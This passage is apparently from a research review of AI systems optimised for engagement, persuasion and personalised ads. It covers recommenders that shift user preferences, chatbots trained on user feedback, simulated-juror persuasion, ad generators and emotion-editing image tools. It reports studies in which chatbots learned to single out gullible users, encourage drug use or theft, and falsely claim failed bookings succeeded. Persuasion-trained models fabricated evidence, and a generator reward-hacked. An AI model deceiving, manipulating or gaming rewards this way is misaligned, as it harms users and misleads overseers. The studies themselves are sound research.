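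In a simulation, the systems achieved these scores:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon system got the most engagement, but its choices were worth about nothing when judged by users' initial tastes. The penalised system did well by all three standards but got 30% less engagement. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company such as Kuaishou would probably disagree, because it counts a change of 0.1% as significant.

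The penalised system's high total is unsurprising, since training rewarded exactly that total. The better evidence is that it scored almost as well when trained on the learned model of users (15.52) as when trained on the simulated users themselves (16.05). However, the learned model overestimated the value of the ordinary long-horizon system's choices. Its estimates were 1.28 when judged by users' initial preferences and 2.05 when judged by the preferences they would have had under random recommendations, while the true values were −0.08 and −1.09. The learned model ranked the systems correctly but underestimated how far the worst one had shifted users' preferences.

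The method assumes that researchers know how people choose given their preferences, and that past logs cover enough different recommenders to predict the effects of a new one. The simulation was also designed to favour manipulation, because users with certain tastes behaved more predictably, so a recommender gained by pushing people towards those tastes. The penalty applies both to harmful changes and to good ones that random recommendations would not have produced.

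### Whose preferences count

The penalty assumes that a person's initial preferences should count. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues examined eight objectives that differ in which preferences they use, and found none that works in general.

The toy case shows the difficulty if we treat the probability of a click as a measure of how much the user values an item. These are the totals over ten rounds:

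| Preferences used to judge the content | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| Hers in each round, as it happens | 5.0 | 8.4 |
| Hers at the start | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Hers at the end | 5.0 | 9.0 |

Recommenders trained on long-term engagement are rewarded in each round according to the user's preferences at that time. Carroll and colleagues analyze a simple class of such models in which a single action can change the user permanently. They prove that if the changed user brings a higher average reward in the long run than the system could get without changing her, every optimal policy changes her when the horizon is long enough. This is because the reward lost by changing her is fixed, while the gain grows with every round.

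Judging the outcome by the user's later preferences gives the system even more freedom. B wins by her final preferences even if there is only one round, because her preferences have already changed by the time she judges. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, where the rater judges a reply after reading it and the reply may have influenced the rating.

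Relying on earlier preferences protects her from B, but it can also lock people into views they would have outgrown, and the system may still influence them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then finds he dislikes the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still acts on his original preferences.

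A short horizon is not a general solution either, because it favours clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. A system with a longer horizon avoids clickbait because it accounts for that loss. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

The most cautious of the eight objectives allows a policy only if every version of the person that could come about would find it at least as good as having no system. If the user would otherwise have seen A, this objective rules out B, because B is worse by her starting preferences. It would also rule out B if A were pop music and B were jazz that she would be glad to have discovered. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with their own example, in which a system turns a man into a conspiracy theorist. Changing the story while keeping every number the same can make the influence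 look desirable. The mathematics therefore cannot determine which influences are acceptable, so the operator has to decide.

Gârbacea (2026) is more optimistic in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. The paper argues that training on averaged preferences serves minorities badly, and that developers can manage manipulation and lock-in by personalising within universal safety limits. It also recommends continuous learning from ratings and engagement so that models keep up with people as they change. Safety limits can exclude the worst content, but a model that follows a person's changing preferences this closely also affects those preferences, and developers cannot tell from its data which changes it caused.

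### Language models and susceptible users

In the simulations described so far, researchers wrote down rules for how users react. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had language models play the users instead. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, over several rounds to produce replies that the simulated users gave a thumbs-up and avoid those they gave a thumbs-down.

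The chatbot talked to users about personal problems, helped them book travel, advised them on risky choices and answered political questions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The chatbot encouraged drug use, violence or theft when a user wanted to hear that these were fine. When the booking tool failed, the chatbot claimed the booking had gone through, because users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it.

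In a more realistic version of the conversations about personal problems, only some users rewarded harmful replies. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while other users seemed independent. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them and tailor its replies, encouraging their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did this even when the descriptions did not make users' gullibility obvious.

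These conversations lasted for a single reply, so the chatbot could not change a user and be rewarded for it later. It learned which users would approve of which replies, and the short horizon did not protect them. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, harm did not increase much further, which they attributed to unstable training. The advice on risky choices is closer to the toy case, because a user who took the harmful step had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. The researchers concede that this set-up is unrealistic.

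The researchers tried two main safeguards. Mixing in standard safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but none of the four variants was clearly best. In the booking task, this filter stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

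Ordinary safety tests mostly failed to detect the problem. Scores for flattery and toxicity often barely changed, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, they were no different from the original model's. If a chatbot harms only those 2%, the share of all users harmed rises by at most two percentage points. Adding safety data improved the test scores but did not make conversations about personal problems much safer. Williams and colleagues also found harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, after the same kind of training, so the problem was not limited to Llama.

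### Competing for an audience

A generator can also learn harmful tactics without knowing anything about the individual. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between them. The model then trained on the version that the majority preferred. In one variant, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

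The trained models' win rate against their original versions was up to 7.5 percentage points above an even split. Harmful content also increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was Llama's social media disinformation, which fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. The abstract reports that a 7.5% gain in engagement on social media came with 188.6% more disinformation. This is the rise in the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 posts in a test set of 1,024. In sales, a 57% increase in misrepresentation by Qwen amounts to five or six extra pitches.

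Some of the abstract's other figures should not be paired. For example, it sets a 4.9% gain in vote share beside a 22.3% increase in disinformation, but the gain comes from Llama and the increase from Qwen, which was trained by a different method. The results also depend on how the audience is described. When the researchers described its members by age, income and similar traits instead of short biographies, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

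Instructions to stay truthful did not prevent these effects. El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, which rejected the job because it concerned elections. They found no comparable block for sales or social media.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarding models directly for changing a listener's mind. The models played prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and had three turns to persuade a simulated juror. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count the claims a model made up.

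With a stubborn juror who began with a 10% belief in guilt, training increased the average shift in belief from 49 to 86 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, leaving the juror about 96% convinced. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also fabricated more when selling a house and giving nutrition advice, two tasks they had not been trained on.

Across 8,800 transcripts, the tactics most closely associated with larger shifts in belief included logical argument as well as misrepresentation, false information and pressure on the juror. The reward did not distinguish between these tactics. Not all of the false claims were deliberate lies. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising their own false claims, even when asked about them outside the role of prosecutor.

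Combining instructions about acceptable tactics, a few honest examples to imitate, and a reward penalty for each kind of misconduct gave the best balance between honesty and persuasion. Training the models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest. The penalty depends on a judge being able to recognise misconduct, which is much easier with a fixed list of evidence than in an ordinary advertisement.

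### Simulated and real users

These experiments show that a training method can find and exploit a weakness in users if they have it. They don't measure how many people have it, or how much content changes real tastes and opinions, because the researchers chose those quantities or left them to a language model. Williams and colleagues reply that their argument requires only a small susceptible minority, which makes the risk plausible but doesn't establish its size.

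A simulated user can also have weaknesses that people lack. Wei and colleagues found that the trained prosecutors' speeches included the phrase "I urge you to update your belief", which seems better suited to a language model asked to report a probability than to a human juror. El and Zou suggest that simulated audiences may prefer text that resembles their own style. Real people can check a claim elsewhere, remember that a seller misled them, or stop using the product.

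El and Zou tested one result on people. Participants compared product descriptions written by Llama before and after training, and preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The rate predicted from the simulated audience was 55.9%. This is good evidence that text that appeals to simulated readers can also appeal to real ones, but only for one model and one task. Participants said which description would make them more likely to buy but did not spend any money, and the test did not measure whether the descriptions misled them.

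Better simulators may narrow the gap between simulated and real users. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to take a user's history and write replies that a judge cannot tell apart from that user's own. But a simulator could write exactly like someone and still be easier or harder to manipulate than that person. To check, researchers would have to expose real people to the manipulation, which Williams and colleagues avoided partly for ethical reasons.

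## Generators trained on clicks and stated preferences

Several companies and university groups have trained generators on the reactions of real people, usually clicks or choices between two images, and some have tested the generators in live products. The systems differ most in how much information about the viewer they use.

### Learning from ads that differ only in their text

Meta's tool for buying ads has a feature called Text Generation, in which a language model suggests other versions of an advertiser's text and the advertiser chooses up to five to run. Meta's delivery system then favours the versions that perform best. The first model behind the feature, released in November 2023, was trained to imitate examples of rewritten ads. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* how they trained a later model,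 AdLlama, on clicks.

Clicks on two unrelated ads are hard to compare, because the picture, the product and the audience all affect them. So the team used data from another Meta tool, which advertisers had long used to try out several human-written texts for the same ad. The team took versions that had each appeared at least 2,000 times and paired those that differed only in their main text, which gave about 7 million pairs. The winner of each pair was the text with the higher *click-through rate* (CTR), the number of clicks divided by the number of times the ad appeared.

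From these pairs the team trained a reward model that gives each text a score *r*. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that turns two scores into the probability that one item beats the other:

P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

Two texts with equal scores are equally likely to win, and a text that leads by one point has a 73% chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded winners as probable as possible. The team also tried predicting each text's click-through rate directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

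The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of its errors come from noise in the data. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.1% and 3.3% and each is shown 2,000 times, the worse text will get more clicks by chance about 36% of the time. Even a perfect judge would therefore agree with the recorded winner in only 64% of such pairs.

We can relate this accuracy to the correlation ρ in the earlier worked example. Under the same assumptions, a predictor picks the better of two random items with probability

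½ + arcsin(ρ) / π

An accuracy of 57% therefore corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.22 between the predicted and recorded performance of an ad's different texts. The correlation with their true performance would be somewhat higher.

In the final stage, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 wrote ads and the reward model scored them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusted the writer to maximise the average of

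*r*(*x*, *y*) − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model) − α × length(*y*)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the generated ad, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new model's probabilities for different texts differ from a reference model's. The KL penalty keeps the new model's output close to ordinary ad language, of which the reward model has seen many examples. The team added the length penalty because the model tended to write overly long ads. The constants β and α set the strength of the two penalties.

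The penalties did not prevent reward hacking. After a certain number of training steps, the scores kept rising but the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. The team therefore used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements to decide when to stop training.

### Ten weeks on Facebook

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an improved imitation model. Together they created about 640,000 ad variations. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7% (p = 0.0296), from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%, or about two extra clicks per thousand views. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 13%, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to twice the estimate. The 6.7% figure adjusts for differences between the advertisers, such as their past click-through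 rates. The raw rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a 13% difference.

Better wording may not account for the whole gain. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations (19.9 each, compared with 16.8), although they did not create more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. But the extra variations also gave Meta's delivery system more versions to choose from, which could raise clicks even if the average text was no better. Advertisers could also edit or ignore the suggestions, so the trial measured the effect of offering AdLlama.

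The trial compared AdLlama with another language model, so it shows what training on clicks adds to imitation, but not whether AdLlama writes better ads than people do. The team trained on clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. The trial did not measure whether people bought more or whether the ads misled them.

AdLlama is an example of aggregate optimisation. Its reward is an average over the thousands of people who saw each ad, and it receives no information about the person who will read the text. It also learned from a fixed record of human-written ads, so there was no closed loop. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of generated ads back into training, which might let the model discover formats that no advertiser has tried. In the trial, advertisers had to select every text before it ran, so they could reject false claims, but they also benefit from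 the clicks.

### Images trained on survey ratings

A generator can also learn from what people say about an ad. The working paper *Automated Alignment* (2024) proposed training an image generator directly on "mindset metrics", survey measures of how consumers respond to advertising. *Can AI Design a Better Ad?* (Miller, 2026) reports on a study of this kind by Mark Heitmann, Tijmen Jansen, Martin Reisenbichler and David Schweidel in the *Journal of Marketing*.

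The researchers removed the text from online car ads and asked people to rate the pictures on seven-point scales for attention, interest, desire and willingness to act. They then trained the image generator Stable Diffusion further on the highest-rated ads, which they tied to a special label. Putting that label in a prompt produced new images in the same style. They tested this with the Polestar 3, a car too recent to appear in the generator's original training data.

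The real ads averaged 3.79 out of seven and the generated ads 4.55, and 47 of the 50 generated ads scored above the real ads' average. Attractiveness alone did not explain the difference, because even the real ads that an automatic measure rated most attractive scored lower than the generated ones. The method worked less well for products that needed to stand out through surprise, as one might expect of a generator trained to resemble ads that people already liked.

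The comparison may have been unfair to the real ads, because people judged them without the words their designers had planned. Participants also only said they would consider buying the car if they were looking for one. The University of Hamburg, where Heitmann and Jansen work, says the images can be adapted to different target groups. This would tailor the images to groups, because the ratings come from panels of people and not from the eventual viewer.

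### Titles for 256 groups of users

Writing a separate text for every viewer is expensive because the number of texts is the number of users multiplied by the number of ads, and ByteDance's Chinese video app Douyin has hundreds of millions of users. *HLLM-Creator* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that personalises the titles of Douyin's search ads. Language models were too slow to write a title while the user waited, so the system writes titles in advance for groups of users with similar predicted interests.

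The system uses three language models. The first turns the title of each ad a user has clicked into a list of numbers. The second condenses up to 500 of these lists into a single list that represents the user. A program then groups users into 256 clusters based on their lists, and the centre of each cluster represents everyone in it. The third model takes a cluster's centre, the original title and the product's selling points, and writes a new title. For each ad, the system writes titles only for the few clusters most likely to be interested. Processing all active ads takes about five hours. When someone searches, the new titles compete with the existing ones.

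The system reads click histories, but it learned to write personalised titles from examples made by a language model, not from clicks. The language model inferred each user's interests and wrote a title to match. The team used this method because advertisers rarely write different titles for different kinds of customer, so few examples existed. After the team removed titles with invented claims, only about a quarter of the 2.6 million samples remained. The finished system still failed the same check on a quarter of its titles, so another filter screens them before anyone sees them.

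Some of the titles name a group, such as "professional women". Others vary the selling points. A user who seems to care about quality of life may read that a product is healthy and smart, but not that it is good value. This may make the ad more relevant, but the user can't tell what the system left out or what it showed other people.

In a live test, the value of conversions to advertisers, which the company calculates as conversions times the advertiser's bid, rose by 0.297%. A broader "advertiser score" rose by 0.476%. Where the system chose a personalised title, the click-through rate was 1.789% higher than for the same ads with the next-best title. The old system already used AI-written titles that matched the user's search, so these gains came on top of any from ordinary AI writing. However, any extra title gives the system another chance to find a good one, and a title will tend to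 look good in the cases where the system chose it. A fairer test would have compared the personalised titles with the same number of new titles written without user data.

Chen and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to compare titles. With only eight clusters, the share of titles it rated better than the original exceeded the share it rated worse by 68 percentage points. Writing for each individual gave an advantage of just 5.4 points over writing for 256 clusters. Much of the improvement over the original titles came from matching the new titles to the search, which requires no user history. If real users' preferences matched GPT-4.1's ratings, individual tailoring would add little in this setting, but only randomised trials of tailored and untailored messages can test that properly.

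### Resembling a past click

*Design Your Ad* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes Uni-AdGen, a system at the online retailer JD.com that uses each customer's own history. A single model generates an ad's text and picture together. The researchers assembled a dataset of 1,145,371 users and almost 19 million clicked ads, an average of more than sixteen per user.

For each new ad, Uni-AdGen draws ten ads the user has clicked on, favouring those for products similar to the one on sale. People click for different reasons, such as a pink background in one ad and the words "baby grade" in another, so the system breaks the old ads into small pieces of text and image. It represents the user by the 40% of pieces it estimates to be most relevant, which it adds to its instructions as a style to follow.

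The team tested the system by holding back one ad that each of 500 users had clicked and measuring how closely the generated ad resembled it. User history raised a text-overlap score from 0.225 to 0.435. Clicks drawn at random from the user's history already raised it to 0.427, so part of the gain may come from learning how JD.com's titles are usually worded. The similarity of image backgrounds rose only from 0.617 to 0.634.

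An ad that resembles one a user has clicked will not necessarily cause another click. Suppose a woman clicks on 4% of the ads she sees with a pink background and 4% of those with a white one. If a shop shows her three times as many pink ads, three quarters of her clicks will be on pink. A generator that imitates her history will make pink ads and score well for similarity, although the colour makes no difference to her. An ad that she would have liked better than the one she clicked would also score lower for being different. To find out what causes clicks, a company has to vary its ads at random, as Meta and ByteDance did.

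*Personalized Image Generation with Reasoning and Reflection* (Ni, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes PEARL, a system that generates pictures based on a user's Amazon reviews or Instagram posts. A language model describes what this history suggests about the person's life and taste, plans a picture, and revises the plan after seeing the first attempt. A flashlight might appear on a hiking trail for someone who buys camping gear, or in an engine bay for someone who repairs cars. One annotator judged that PEARL's pictures fitted the user's history better than those of older systems in 19 of 25 product scenes and 16 of 25 social media images. The users themselves did not judge the pictures. Since the reviews and posts were public, an operator could use this method without access to a platform's private logs.

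The evidence for NextAds, the proposal for personalised video ads discussed earlier, has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues made videos for 250 user-product pairs and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate them out of ten. Personalisation raised the score for matching the user's preferred style from 1.77 to 7.12, and the score for matching their preferred content from 1.52 to 5.09. But Gemini saw the same history that had shaped the videos, so these scores mainly show that the generator followed its instructions. The experiment also did not test the closed loop, because the team left two proposed components for future work, one that checks each ad and one that revises it after viewers react.

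They also tried inserting ads into a video the user was already watching. In one example, a host who is about to eat spicy food picks up a bottle of Coca-Cola. The score for fitting into the surrounding video rose from 3.89 to 8.67, but the score for accuracy about the product fell from 9.58 to 7.89. Personalisation sometimes distorted the product's appearance. For example, a Nike fan's version of an Adidas shoe had curves like the Nike swoosh. Kuaishou's live test of generated video ads is better evidence that personalised video affects what people do.

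### A reward model for one person

In *Personalize at Test Time* (October 2026), Bai, Hu and colleagues give each user their own small reward model. Their method uses a public collection of people's choices between two generated images.

The researchers had a model label 50,000 images with about 512 visual attributes, including art styles, colours and moods. They compressed these attributes into 50 dimensions and trained a network to score any image on each of them. Everyone shares these scores, while each user has 50 personal weights:

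reward for user *u* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₅₀*s*₅₀

The method uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as Meta but fits the weights to one person's choices. For example, if the only dimensions were vivid colour and clutter, with weights of 1.2 and −0.5, an image scoring 1 for colour and 0 for clutter would have a reward of 1.2, and an image scoring 0 for colour and 1 for clutter would have a reward of −0.5. The model would then give an 85% chance that this user prefers the first image. For users with few recorded choices, the method starts from weights shared by everyone and penalises large personal deviations.

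The researchers held back 50 choices from each of 631 users and predicted about 77% of them correctly with personal weights, compared with about 70% with one set of weights for everybody. Personal weights improved accuracy even for users with only 11 to 20 choices to learn from, and the gain ranged from 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points depending on how many choices were available.

This is unusually direct evidence of how much knowing about the individual can add to knowing about the average person. With the conversion used for AdLlama, accuracy rises from a correlation of about 0.58 to 0.75. In the earlier worked example, that would raise the expected reaction to the best of 1,000 items from 1.9 to 2.4 standard deviations. The conversion is rough. The data also suit personalisation well, because these people made dozens of deliberate choices between pictures. Their clicks on ads might reveal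 much less about them.

The method makes each new image with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. The program calculates how a small change in the starting noise would affect the user's predicted reward, makes the change, and repeats this 30 times. The generator stays the same, so an operator would need to store only a few numbers for each user.

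The resulting images beat the standard generator's in 63.0% of comparisons, while images made by adding a written profile of the user to the prompt beat them in 55.7%. But GPT-5.5 judged these comparisons, using a profile it had built from ten of the user's recorded choices. The users never saw the images, so the results don't show whether they would prefer them. The 77% accuracy doesn't show this either, because it applies to ordinary images and not to ones that a search has pushed towards high scores.

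It's also possible to adapt the generator's weights to a user. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *ImageGem*, collected data from Civitai, a website where people share image generators that they have customised. The dataset covers 57,000 users, 242,000 customised models and about 5 million images. Each customised model is a set of weights, which the researchers treat as a point in space. They find the direction *v* that best separates the models a user likes from the rest and move a model along it:

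new weights = old weights + α*v*

A larger α makes the change stronger. In this method, the direction *v* represents the user's taste.

### Who chooses the target

*Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) presents MultiBO, a tool that lets the user choose what it aims for, whereas operators made that choice for all the systems described so far. MultiBO is for someone who has a picture in mind, such as the street where she grew up, but cannot describe it well enough in a prompt. It shows her four images, she picks the closest, and it uses her choice to make four more, for up to 50 rounds.

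MultiBO estimates how satisfied she would be with images it has not yet shown her, and how uncertain each estimate is. It then picks new images that are likely to please her or to reduce that uncertainty. Fifty choices are far too few to search every possible arrangement of pixels, so it searches a much smaller set of changes to the generator's internal representation of the image.

In the tests, a person picked a target image and tried to reach it through these choices. The results were closer to the target than when automatic similarity measures replaced the person, even though those measures could compare each image with the target directly. As few as 50 choices by a person can therefore guide a generator well.

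Like the phone company's system in the earlier example, MultiBO is a closed loop that adapts to one person. The woman using MultiBO chooses its goal, knows that her choices steer it, and can stop when she likes, whereas the man in the phone company example didn't choose the goal or know that he was steering anything.

Her choices are also much more informative than clicks. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Picking one of four images can provide at most two bits, so 50 rounds can provide up to 100. Whether somebody clicks on an ad with a 3% click-through rate provides at most 0.19 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always no. An operator would have to show one person more than 500 ads to be able to learn as much. This helps explain why Meta pooled the clicks of thousands of people and ByteDance grouped its users. Watch time, facial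 expressions or brain recordings might reveal more per showing than clicks do.

An operator could also learn a person's taste from a tool she uses for her own purposes. The 50 weights that Bai and colleagues fit to each user describe which images they prefer, whatever the images are for. A company could learn these weights while someone makes pictures for fun, then use them to design the ads she sees.

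## Laboratory tests of media aimed at an emotion or a brain response

Clicks and choices between pictures are only indirect evidence of how a person feels. Some researchers have built systems that target feelings directly, altering a picture to try to make people calmer, happier or sadder. Others try to produce a pattern of brain activity. Their experiments define success differently, and some never asked viewers about emotions.

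### Depicted, predicted, reported and felt emotion

The emotion a picture *depicts* can differ from the emotion someone *feels* on seeing it. A photograph of women crying outside a church, for example, could come from a funeral or a wedding. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Emotion Editing* (Zhan, Gu and Fang, 2026) takes this example from a 2002 experiment by the psychologist Kevin Ochsner and colleagues, in which participants felt less bad about photographs after reinterpreting them. Researchers cannot observe feelings directly, so they rely on what viewers tell them (*reported* emotion) or on a model's estimate (*predicted* emotion).

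Many tests of emotional image editing measure how well an image depicts an emotion, not whether viewers feel it. In the user study for *Barycentric Guidance* (2026), a method for changing facial expressions, people saw two edits of the same face and chose the one that better represented the target emotion. In *IECLA* (2026), forty reviewers scored edits for how well they expressed the target emotion and how natural they looked.

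*EmoKGEdit* (2026) comes closer to measuring the viewer's reaction. Thirty-two people rated, from 0 to 5, how strongly each edited picture activated an emotion. The new method averaged 3.98, and the best of three older methods averaged 3.02. But people also found the new method's pictures much more attractive (4.12 compared with 2.52), and they may have given pictures they liked higher scores on every measure.

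The experiments in the rest of this section measured reactions within seconds or minutes. Someone who rates a picture as calming right after seeing it may be no calmer an hour later.

### Steering a picture with a predictor

*Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media* (Gebhardt, Willardt and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to help people spend less time online by making the pictures in their feeds less exciting. The researchers trained a neural network on 20,460 pictures that people had rated for earlier research. It learned to predict a picture's *valence* (how pleasant it is) and *arousal* (how intense it is). On scales from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by an average of 0.11 for valence and 0.12 for arousal.

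The target was neutral valence (0.5) and no arousal (0). The distance from the target is

distance = (predicted valence − 0.5)² + (predicted arousal − 0)²

Suppose a holiday photograph has a predicted valence of 0.8 and arousal of 0.6. Its distance is 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45. Lowering the valence by 0.1 reduces the distance to 0.40, while lowering the arousal by 0.1 reduces it to 0.34, so the method will prioritize lowering arousal.

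To edit an existing photograph with a diffusion model, the method first works backwards to find the noise from which the model would recreate it. It then removes the noise again step by step, and at each step it calculates

noise to remove = *w* × (estimate with caption) + (1 − *w*) × (estimate without caption) + *s* × (gradient of the distance)

The caption describes the original photograph, so the first two terms keep the new picture close to that photograph. The gradient points in the direction in which the distance grows fastest, so subtracting it moves the picture towards the target. Larger values of *s* produce a stronger emotional change. Gebhardt and colleagues used *w* = 2 and *s* = 0.2, and each picture took about 69 seconds.

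An operator could instead set the target to high arousal, and Gebhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the same technique could increase engagement. The predictor learned from many people's ratings and uses no information about the individual viewer, so the technique optimises for people in aggregate.

### Calmer pictures in a rating study and a feed

In the rating study, 56 people each saw twelve photographs in five versions: the original, a grey version, a diffusion edit and edits by two simpler methods that mainly changed colour and contrast. The diffusion edits lowered reported arousal by 0.45 standard deviations and raised valence from slightly negative to about neutral. People rated their quality about as highly as that of the originals. The grey versions lowered arousal by 0.68 standard deviations, but people rated their quality lower than that of the originals. A direct comparison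 found no difference in quality between the diffusion edits and the grey versions, so the diffusion edits' advantage in quality is uncertain.

The two simpler methods lowered perceived quality without detectably reducing arousal. By the predictor's estimate, however, they moved pictures closer to the target than the diffusion method did. An operator that relied only on predicted emotion would therefore have chosen the wrong method.

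Gebhardt and colleagues then tested the diffusion edits in a simulated social media feed, with preregistered hypotheses. Participants browsed for five minutes, starting in a feed of original, grey or diffusion-edited pictures. After 30 seconds, they could switch to a second feed of unedited pictures. The main outcome was the time they spent in the first feed. The analysis covers 182 of the 188 participants because the team could not match the other six to their questionnaires.

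The time did not differ between the groups (p = 0.87), and neither did reported valence. Reported arousal was not detectably lower with either kind of edited picture than with the originals. The shift in emotion in the paper's title comes from the rating study. The pictures in the feed study also favoured the method, because the team kept only the 268 of 812 Instagram pictures that the diffusion model had changed visibly and without obvious flaws. However, participants rated their emotions only once, for the whole feed, so the study could have missed a small effect.

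In an analysis not planned in advance, the team looked only at the 171 people who switched feeds before time ran out. Among them, those with diffusion-edited or grey pictures left sooner than those with originals. This comparison is hard to interpret because it leaves out everyone who stayed to the end: six people with diffusion edits, four with grey pictures and one with originals. If the diffusion and original groups had both averaged exactly 120 seconds, leaving out those who stayed for all 300 seconds would reduce the averages to about 101 and 117 seconds, a 16-second gap caused entirely by the exclusions.

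The edits also changed what the photographs showed. The diffusion model made people look older and less conventionally attractive, added clothing, altered their expressions and sometimes removed people from the picture. It made animals less baby-like. In several cases it changed people's apparent skin tone. Gebhardt and colleagues trace this to the predictor, which learned mostly from ratings by people in Western countries. If those ratings vary with the age or skin colour of the people in the pictures, the gradient will push the edits to change those features too. The people in the photographs had not consented to any of these changes.

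### A filter that users choose

*Learned Parametric Emotion Editing* (Rochi, Schubert and Gebhardt, 2026) avoids these changes by adjusting only properties of the whole frame, such as exposure, saturation, contrast and blur. The filter can therefore make a scene duller without adding clothes to the people in it. A small neural network sets all the adjustments for a frame at once, which takes 3.7 milliseconds instead of about 80 seconds. The team built an Android app that runs it on Instagram videos as they play, updating the settings every 60 frames and moving gradually from the old ones to the new.

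In a study of 54 people, the filtered pictures lowered reported arousal about as much as grey ones did, and participants rated the filtered pictures higher in quality. Participants rated edited pictures, so the study does not show whether the app would reduce their time on Instagram. Rochi and colleagues say the earlier feed experiment reduced browsing time, but the total time had not changed.

The filter is also fairly weak. When the team set it to change predicted arousal by 0.4, predicted arousal changed by only about 0.11. The filter can make pictures more intense as well as calmer, because it was trained on shifts in both directions.

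The lonely man in the earlier example could install the app to make late-night videos less gripping, knowing what it does and why, whereas a platform could edit its feed secretly. Gebhardt and colleagues argue that emotional editing can be legitimate if users start it themselves, it serves their own goals, they know how it works and they can undo it. They also point out that people often open social media for its emotional effects, so a useful tool would have to recognise when someone does not want to be calmed down. They cite earlier work that used colour changes to make surgical images less repulsive, which could help people who need to look at them.

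### A memory of one person's reactions

The predictors described so far give everyone the same edit. *Personalized Emotional Intelligence in Generative AI through Symbolic Affective Reasoning* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes EROS, which adapts its edits to one person without retraining a model. Given a photograph and a positive or negative target, EROS finds the part of the picture that contributes most to the predicted emotion, such as a burning house, and looks for a replacement in a large collection of ideas. Lin and Zhang built the collection from about 120,000 pictures with emotion labels, using GPT-4 to write the ideas.

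Each idea combines an object, a quality, an action and a setting, such as a joyful woman dancing in a sunny field. A diffusion model repaints the chosen part of the photograph. If the emotion predictor's confidence that the result fits the target emotion is below 70%, EROS repaints a larger area.

The user then says whether the picture evoked the target emotion. EROS stores each accepted idea with the original photograph, so that it can reuse the idea on similar ones. It splits rejected ideas into their parts and counts the rejections of each part. It discards a later idea because of its object with probability

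rejections of that object / rejections of all objects

If a user has rejected skulls three times and lions once, EROS discards an idea containing a skull 75% of the time. It stops suggesting an object after more than three rejections in a row, but would keep suggesting skulls to a user who finds them exciting.

In the main test of the complete system, 35 people each judged edits of 20 photographs. They saw up to five attempts per photograph from EROS and from a rival system that used OpenAI's models to plan its edits. EROS succeeded on the first attempt in 74.90% of cases, compared with 69.42% for the rival, and within five attempts in 98.71%. Participants knew the target when they judged each picture, so someone told that a picture should be positive may have agreed that it was without feeling any happier.

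The high success rate after five attempts could occur without any learning about the user. If every attempt had the same 74.9% chance of success, 99.9% of photographs would succeed within five. In a separate online experiment, Lin and Zhang prevented EROS from using its memory and compared it with the same kind of rival. It succeeded on 77.75% of first attempts and 97.30% within five. The experiments differed in participants and procedures, so comparing their results cannot establish how much the memory helps, but there is no sign of a large benefit.

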